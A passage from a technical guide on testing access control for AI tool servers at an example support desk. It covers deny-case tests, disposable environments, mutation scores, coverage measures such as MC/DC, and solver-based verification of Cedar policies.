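| Change | Why the code pipeline may miss it | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| A role edited in the identity provider | The edit happens in an administration screen | The completeness check, and server tests for the affected identities |
| A new tool | It may come from another team's server | The completeness check, then policy and server tests for every identity |
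| A changed tool description | The handler stays the same, but the model may call it more often | Live-model tests, and server tests if the arguments changed |
| A new model version | The provider may update a model without notice | Live-model tests |
| A new protocol or library version | The rules stay the same, but refusals may look different | All server tests |

Bhardwaj illustrates the problem with an invented support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday but only 71% by Wednesday, after the provider silently updates the model. A fixed model version helps where the provider offers one, and the weekly run covers other cases.

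Protocol updates can affect the tests. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol changed its error code for a missing resource from -32002 to -32602. The specification's example of an unknown tool also uses -32602, so a test that accepts that code as a refusal could pass because the tool name is misspelt.

The protocol recommends, but does not require, that servers notify subscribed clients when their tool list changes, so the nightly comparison is still necessary.

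### Disposable environments

When a deny case fails, the server may have carried out the forbidden action. A failed refund test may pay out money, and a failed `delete_ticket` test may delete a customer's ticket. The suite therefore needs a disposable environment.

Cleaning up after the tests is less reliable. Glama's *MCP-Strapi Integration Tests* describes an open-source suite that calls MCP tools under different roles on a running copy of Strapi, a content-management system. The tests delete the entries, users and files they create. But if a server wrongly let a test delete an existing article, this clean-up would not restore it.

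The support desk should destroy its database at the end of the run and also restore it before every case. Otherwise, a failed `change_role` case could leave Vera as an administrator for the rest of the run. The test program should also not start unless it finds a marker that exists only in disposable environments. Without that check, one wrong address in a settings file could send 300 forbidden calls to the production server.

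### Test credentials

A test suite that can log in as every identity also holds the administrator's credentials. The Strapi tests, for example, need a super administrator's email address and password. One part of the suite also runs its own token issuer, and the role in the token overrides the role stored in Strapi. Anyone with the issuer's signing key could therefore create an administrator token for any server that trusts the issuer. To limit this risk, the suite generates a new key for each run and never saves it to a file.

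Production servers should not trust the test issuer or contain the test accounts. The desk can check this by sending production a harmless `search_tickets` request with a test token and confirming that the server rejects it. If outsiders can propose code changes, the CI system should withhold the credentials from test runs of those changes, because the proposed code could print them.

### Skipped and retried tests

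A build can succeed without running any deny cases. By default, Open Policy Agent's test command succeeds even if a misspelt name causes it to run no tests, but the `--fail-on-empty` option makes it fail in that case. The command also skips any test whose name begins with `todo_`. The Strapi suite skips the related tests if the Editor or Author role is missing. The pipeline should therefore compare the planned case identifiers with the saved results at the end of each run, and treat a skipped case as missing.

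Automatic retries can hide real failures. Bhardwaj cites research in which 2% to 16% of test failures in large projects were flaky, meaning the result varied without any change to the code. Teams often respond by rerunning failed tests and accepting a later pass. Suppose the desk runs two copies of its server, and one still has old code without the role check. If each request goes to either copy at random, a test allowed three attempts will pass seven times out of eight.

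If the retry does not restore the database, it may also pass only because the first attempt already refunded the invoice. The pipeline can rerun an inconclusive case, such as one with an expired token, but it should never replace a failure with a later pass.

### Exceptions with an owner and an expiry date

Sometimes a team has to release before it can fix a known fault. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* lets developers list the tests they expect to fail. The build passes if only those tests fail. If a listed test starts to pass, the build fails until somebody removes it from the list, so an old entry can't hide the fault if it returns.

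That list has two weaknesses for authorisation tests. Its entries have no owner or expiry date, and it accepts the failure of a listed test whatever the cause. An exception at the support desk could contain more detail:

```yaml
case: deny-0173
expected_failure: auditors can refund up to 50 euros
reason: fix due in the next release; finance reviews these refunds daily
owner: head of finance
expires: 2026-12-19
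```

The test keeps running, and the build fails if an auditor can refund 51 euros or if the exception has expired. The exception's owner should have the authority to accept the financial risk, which a developer usually doesn't have. If the desk decides to let auditors issue small refunds permanently, it should update the written permissions and remove the exception.

### Scheduled tests against staging

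An administrator can mistakenly give the auditors a role that allows refunds, even when nobody is changing code. A nightly test would catch this if the desk first copied production's roles, groups and grants into staging, a separate system for testing. The test would fail because the staging server would accept refunds from auditors, which the written permissions deny.

OpenFGA's tests can also run on a schedule. Its GitHub action can test a live OpenFGA server, and when it does, it ignores the model in the test file. Testing the live server can reveal that the deployed rules differ from the ones in the repository.

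A nightly run still leaves auditors able to issue refunds for several hours, and it misses any grant that somebody adds and removes during the day. The desk can compare production's role export with the written permissions every few minutes, because the comparison only reads data. The staging calls also test whether the server applies new roles correctly. For example, the server may keep using a cached copy of a role after an administrator removes it.

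A failure in the nightly run can't block the role change, which is already live, so the alert should go to someone who can withdraw the role immediately.

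## What can inspection establish about coverage?

Suppose a security reviewer has the support desk's repository but no access to the running system. The pipeline has just passed, and she must judge whether the deny cases cover everyone who could reach `issue_refund`. She can read the tool's code, the access rules, the tests and the coverage report, or run a program that analyses the rules mathematically. Each kind of inspection can prove something but misses a different fault.

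| Inspection | What it can prove | A fault that escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the tool's code | Every path to the payment passes a check | A group in the directory that gives auditors the billing manager role |
| Reading the policy | What the written rules say about a caller and a tool | A handler that never consults the rules |
| Reading the test suite | Which identities, tools and records the tests use | A role that the testers had never heard of |
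| Reading a coverage report | Which lines or rules ran during the tests | A check that nobody wrote, which has no line to count |
| Formal analysis of the policy | No request that the policy can express breaks a stated requirement | A handler that asks the policy about the wrong caller |

Reading code works best for finding a check that is missing altogether, as when the ScopeGate audit found three toolkits with no default check on argument values. But the code doesn't show how an operator has configured it, so a reviewer may approve a role checker that is switched off in production.

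A policy can also mislead its reader. Cedar, an open-source language for access rules, denies a request if no `permit` rule matches or if any `forbid` rule does. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error during evaluation. Suppose the desk forbids all calls from accounts whose `status` is "suspended". One old account, suspended before the desk introduced that field, has no `status`. The `forbid` rule causes an error, so Cedar ignores it, and a `permit` rule allows the account's calls. The reviewer would find nothing wrong with the rule, because the fault is in the account's record.

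### Four roles out of four

The desk's documentation lists four roles, and its suite tests each of them with all six tools. The coverage report therefore reads 24 out of 24, or 100%. The handler for `issue_refund` begins with this check:

```
if caller.role in {"viewer", "support_agent"}:
    refuse()
```

This is correct with four roles, since the other two may issue refunds. Then a client organisation creates the refund auditor role on an administration screen. The new role isn't on the list, so the server pays any refund an auditor requests. All 24 tests still pass, and the report still shows 100%.

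Five roles and six tools make 30 pairs, so the true figure is 80%. It falls to 44% if we count all nine kinds of identity in the export, which make 54 pairs. The repository shows which pairs the suite tests, but not how many exist in the running system, and that number can change without a commit. A reviewer would not find the gap by reading more closely, because the documentation, the code and the tests are consistent. The pipeline's completeness check can find it only because it reads the live export.

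### Identities missing from the export

Even the live directory doesn't list every identity, because some exist only while the system is running. For example, the reporting agent's rights depend on the person it acts for, so no record describes in advance the rights it has when it acts for Priya instead of Bruno.

Stale tokens cause a similar problem, because the directory lists a demoted billing manager as an ordinary viewer even if her old token still carries the manager role. Group memberships are on record, but ten groups allow 1,024 combinations, and one new membership can give a user a combination that nobody has held before.

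Exceptions in the code are harder still to find from an export. Suppose that during an outage a developer let Dana, a support agent, issue refunds by adding her account number to the handler:

```
if caller.id == 4417 or may_refund(caller, invoice):
    pay(invoice, amount)
else:
    refuse()
```

The export shows no difference between Dana and the other support agents, so a tester who groups accounts by effective permissions would put them together and probably test somebody else. The coverage report counts every line and both branches as covered, because Bruno's allow case runs the payment and Vera's deny case runs the refusal. Only a report that tracks each condition separately would show that `caller.id == 4417` has never been true.

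A reader who opened that file would notice the exception in seconds. In *Mutation Analysis for Security*, Ennahbaoui and El Hajji (2013) call this kind of access control a hidden mechanism and propose removing such mechanisms so that the access policy can evolve.

### Policy mutants

A coverage report counts what ran during the tests but doesn't measure whether the tests would detect a fault. Researchers measure fault detection with policy mutants, which are copies of the access rules with one deliberate fault each. They run the test suite against every mutant and count a mutant as killed if at least one test fails.

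Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. Researchers call them equivalent and leave them out of the count. If a suite kills *K* of *M* mutants and *E* are equivalent, its mutation score is

*K* / (*M* − *E*)

*Mutation Analysis of NGAC Policies* (Chen, Dubrovenski and Xu, 2021) gives an example with 1,000 mutants, of which 120 are equivalent. A test suite that kills 748 of the other 880 has a score of 748/880, or 85%.

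At the support desk, the simplest mutants each reverse one cell of the original matrix. A suite with only the 12 allow cases kills the 12 mutants that remove a permission but misses the 12 that grant one, so it scores 50%.

### Rule coverage and MC/DC

In *Defining and Measuring Policy Coverage in Testing Access Control Policies*, Martin, Xie and Yu proposed an early coverage measure for access rules. A test covers a rule if the rule applies to the test's request, and rule coverage is the share of rules that at least one test covers. They warned that faults may remain even when the tests cover every rule. For example, the support desk's 12 allow cases make each of its 12 grants apply once, so they reach 100% rule coverage without any deny cases.

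Decision coverage is stricter because it also requires tests in which each rule's conditions are false and tests in which evaluating them causes an error. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), mentioned earlier, comes from aviation software and tests each condition separately. A rule with *n* conditions joined by "and" needs *n* + 1 tests, one with every condition true and one for each condition in which only that condition is false. The desk's refund rule for billing managers has four conditions (role, tool, organisation and account state), so it needs Bruno's allow case and four near-miss cases.

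Xu and colleagues generated tests for each criterion from nine XACML policies with up to 1,280 rules, then ran them against mutants made in 14 ways. Two years later, in *Automated Strong Mutation Testing of XACML Policies*, Xu, Shrestha and Shen (2020) created four more policies by adding rules and more complex expressions to one of the original nine.

| Tests generated for | Average mutation score, 2018 policies | Range on the four new policies |
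|---|---|---|
| Rule coverage | 50.1% | 26–48% |
| Decision coverage | 63.0% | 50–68% |
| MC/DC | 99.98% | 51–74% |
| Each mutant in turn | Not tried | 100% |

The 2018 study concluded that rule coverage is far from adequate. Its tests killed none of the mutants that made a rule's target or condition always true. A test in which the rule already applied gives the same answer before and after such a change. Deny cases are meant to find these faults, because a granting rule with such a fault applies too widely.

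The near-perfect figure for MC/DC needs more caution because over 98% of the 2018 mutants came from four sizes of one healthcare policy, so the averages mostly describe that policy. On the new policies, all the mutants that survived the MC/DC tests were of four types, three of which disable or delete a rule. A test kills a mutant only if it reaches the altered rule, makes that rule give a different result, and thereby changes the final decision. MC/DC doesn't guarantee that the final decision changes, since another rule may lead to the same one.

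Tests made from the mutants do guarantee it, and a constraint solver can generate them. The largest new policy, with 612 rules, needed 1,901 of these tests, compared with 650 for MC/DC. A person still has to decide the correct answer to each test. In the experiments, the original policy supplied the expected answers, so even a perfect score would not show that the policy was right.

The score also depends on the choice of mutants. When Xu and colleagues used only the eight types of mutation common in earlier research, the same decision-coverage tests scored 99.98% instead of 63.0%. The denominator of a mutation score includes only injected faults, so the score doesn't measure whether the tests would catch other faults.

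Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in tests of rules that change permissions when an event occurs. Their tests triggered every such rule at least once and killed 60% of the mutants in a law firm's policy and 87% in a system for grant proposals. But in both systems they killed less than 5% of the mutants that made a rule respond to an extra event, because they showed that each rule acted when it should but hardly ever that it otherwise stayed inactive.

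### Tests that change one attribute

Pretschner and colleagues found that pairwise tests generated without using the policy did no better than random ones. They also report which policy-based tests worked. Each rule in their four policies names a role, a permission and a context, such as "working day" or "holiday". They built eight kinds of suite by keeping or changing each of these three parts, and compared each with random suites of about the same size.

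| Part of the rule that the tests change | Better than random | About equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 policies | 1 | 0 |
| Role | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Permission | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Context | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Role and permission | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Role and context | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Permission and context | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Only the suites that changed the role alone or the permission alone won on all four policies. This is weak support for near-miss tests, because some of the rules were prohibitions, so changing one part could turn a forbidden request into a permitted one, and because the two suites contained 40% to 50% of all possible tests.

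### Mutants of a tool server

A tool server can fail even when its policy is correct, so the desk should inject faults into the server as well. Ennahbaoui and El Hajji suggest creating mutants by removing the code for authentication or access rights, or by giving write access to an application that should only read. Three kinds of mutant suit the support desk if each of its six tools checks the caller's role, organisation and account state separately.

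| Mutation | Example | Number | Deny case that should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one check | `issue_refund` no longer compares organisations | 18 | Bruno's refund on another organisation's invoice |
| Widen one role | Viewers gain `issue_refund` | 12 | Vera's refund |
| Move one check after the write | `issue_refund` pays, then checks the role | 12 | Vera's refund, but only through the state diff |

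One of these 42 mutants is equivalent. Every role may call `search_tickets`, so deleting the role check from that tool changes nothing. That leaves 41 for the suite to kill, and the result depends heavily on what the suite contains:

| Suite | Mutants killed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The 24 cells of the matrix, with the caller's own records and active accounts | 21 | 51% |
| The 48 near-miss cases, checking only the response | 29 | 71% |
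| The 48 near-miss cases, checking the response and the stored data | 41 | 100% |

The first suite misses every fault in the organisation and account checks. The second misses all 12 mutants that write before they check, because these mutants still return a correct 403.

At five seconds per case, running the 48 near-miss cases against all 42 mutants takes under three hours, and less if each run stops at the first failure. The expected results have to stay fixed, because if the generator rebuilt them from a policy that lets viewers issue refunds, Vera's refund would become an allow case and the mutant would survive. Since the mutants are deliberately insecure servers, they should run only in the disposable environment.

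### What a solver can prove

No suite can try every request, but for some policy languages a program can analyse all of them at once. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. *Cedar* (2024) describes a compiler that turns two sets of rules into a formula that is true for any request that one set allows and the other does not. The analysis returns such a request if one exists, along with the data about users and records that makes it possible. If the solver proves that none exists, the two sets are equivalent. The designers limited the language to keep such questions decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always answer them. Zelkova, Amazon's analyser for AWS access policies, is an earlier tool of the same kind.

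The desk could use this to compare its policy with a stated limit, such as "only billing managers and administrators may issue refunds". If the faulty list of refused roles had been in the policy instead of the handler, the solver could have generated a role that was neither viewer nor support agent and reported that its holder could issue refunds, even if nobody knew about the refund auditor. It would also cover people who belong to two groups, as Priya does, whether or not the directory contains any. For faults in the rules themselves, this is much stronger evidence than a test suite can give.

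Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) give an example of a failed proof in *AutoCedar*. They took a music-sharing app's policy and deleted the rule that nobody may download a track under embargo. The solver then returned a request that the remaining rules wrongly allowed, in which the album's producer downloads an embargoed track.

The proof covers only requests that the policy's schema can describe. The schema lists the types of user and record, their attributes and the possible actions. In the music example, one possible schema gives each user a role such as "band member". A rule based on that role would let a member of any band download the album, and no later check could detect the mistake, because the schema doesn't record who belongs to which band. If the support desk's schema left out the organisation that owns an invoice, the solver could not check whether Bruno may refund another organisation's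 invoice.

The stated requirements can also be wrong. AutoCedar has a language model write the policy and returns it only if the solver verifies it against requirements that a person or another model has reviewed. In a test on 200 tasks with known correct policies, it returned 197 verified policies, of which 178 permitted exactly the right requests and 19 did not.

Finally, a proof about the policy says nothing about the code that uses it. Martin and colleagues assume that the component that evaluates the rules works correctly, and Chen and colleagues deliberately test policies without the enforcement points. A handler might contain this line:

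```
allowed = policy.check(SERVER_ACCOUNT, "issue_refund", invoice)
```

The policy correctly allows the server's own account to issue refunds, so Vera gets her money. Another tool might never call `policy.check`. Someone reading the code could find either fault in a handler she read, and a deny case that sends Vera's token to the running tool would reveal it in the deployed system.

### The undecidability result

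Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved a narrower result than the one people sometimes cite them for, that nobody can verify access control. Their paper, *Protection in Operating Systems*, describes a system as a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or process, and a column for each object. Each cell contains the subject's rights over the object. A finite list of commands can change the table. A command first checks that certain rights are present, then enters or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects.

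A starting table is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can add that right to a cell that didn't contain it before. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every such system and every starting table, whether the table is safe for a given right.

The proof shows that these tables can imitate any Turing machine, a simple abstract model of a computer. Each subject represents one cell of the machine's tape, and its rights over itself represent the symbol in that cell and the machine's current state. A chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict whether it will for every machine.

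Several important cases fall outside the theorem:

- In a fixed policy, no command changes the table, so asking whether Vera may issue a refund today is a matter of looking it up. The solver's questions about Cedar policies are also about fixed rules.
- If each command performs only one operation, an algorithm can decide safety. Harrison and colleagues considered such systems too limited to be realistic.
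- If no command can create subjects or objects, safety is decidable, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the computation is probably too slow for large systems.
- In a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, the time needed to decide security grows only in proportion to the system's size, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*.
- A person may still be able to prove that one particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result should not discourage people who verify operating systems.

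The support desk is an easy case of the last kind. Its `change_role` tool is a command that enters rights, and an administrator can use it to give anyone any role. Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects, such as these administrators, before asking about safety. Without them, nobody may call `change_role`, so if that is the only way to gain a role, no sequence of permitted calls can give Vera the right to issue refunds. This argument assumes that `change_role` refuses everyone else, which its deny cases need to test.

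### Evidence from the running system

The total needed to calculate coverage has to come from the running system, starting with a list of live accounts. A script can read each account's roles, groups, direct grants, organisation and state, sort the accounts into categories by these attributes, and list the categories that have no test. The desk might learn that its suite represents 3,988 of its 4,000 accounts and that the other 12 hold an untested custom role.

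Comparing accounts within a group can reveal exceptions like Dana's. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* describes Bazz, a tool that uses one table of the resources each user can reach and another of the groups each user belongs to. It reports users whose access differs from that of the rest of their group. At the support desk, the access table would have to record what the server actually allows, since the role export shows nothing unusual about Dana. Bazz assumes that most permissions are correct, so it would not report a mistake that affects a whole group. It also raises some false alarms.

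Production access logs also show identities that exist only at run time. Each entry should record the account, the role in the token, any agent acting for the user, the tool, the record's organisation and the decision. The desk can then list every combination that has occurred in production but has no test. In one month, this might include the reporting agent acting for Priya and a token that still carried a revoked role. The logs would also show any successful refund by Dana, which would contradict the expected result for support agents.

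Complaints are a poor substitute for this comparison. According to the survey, systems with overly broad permissions behave normally, so nobody complains. It cites Capital One, which discovered a breach affecting more than 100 million people four months after the initial misconfiguration. Logs show only the calls that people have made, so Dana's exception won't appear if she has never used it. If the server logs its own account instead of the caller's, every entry shows the same account.

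The mutation score instead gives evidence of whether the tests would detect a fault in a check they are supposed to cover. When a mutant survives, the desk should add a case that kills it or record why it is equivalent. The recorded reason can later stop being true. For example, the `search_tickets` mutant is equivalent only because every current role may search, so the desk has to reconsider it whenever someone adds a role to the directory.
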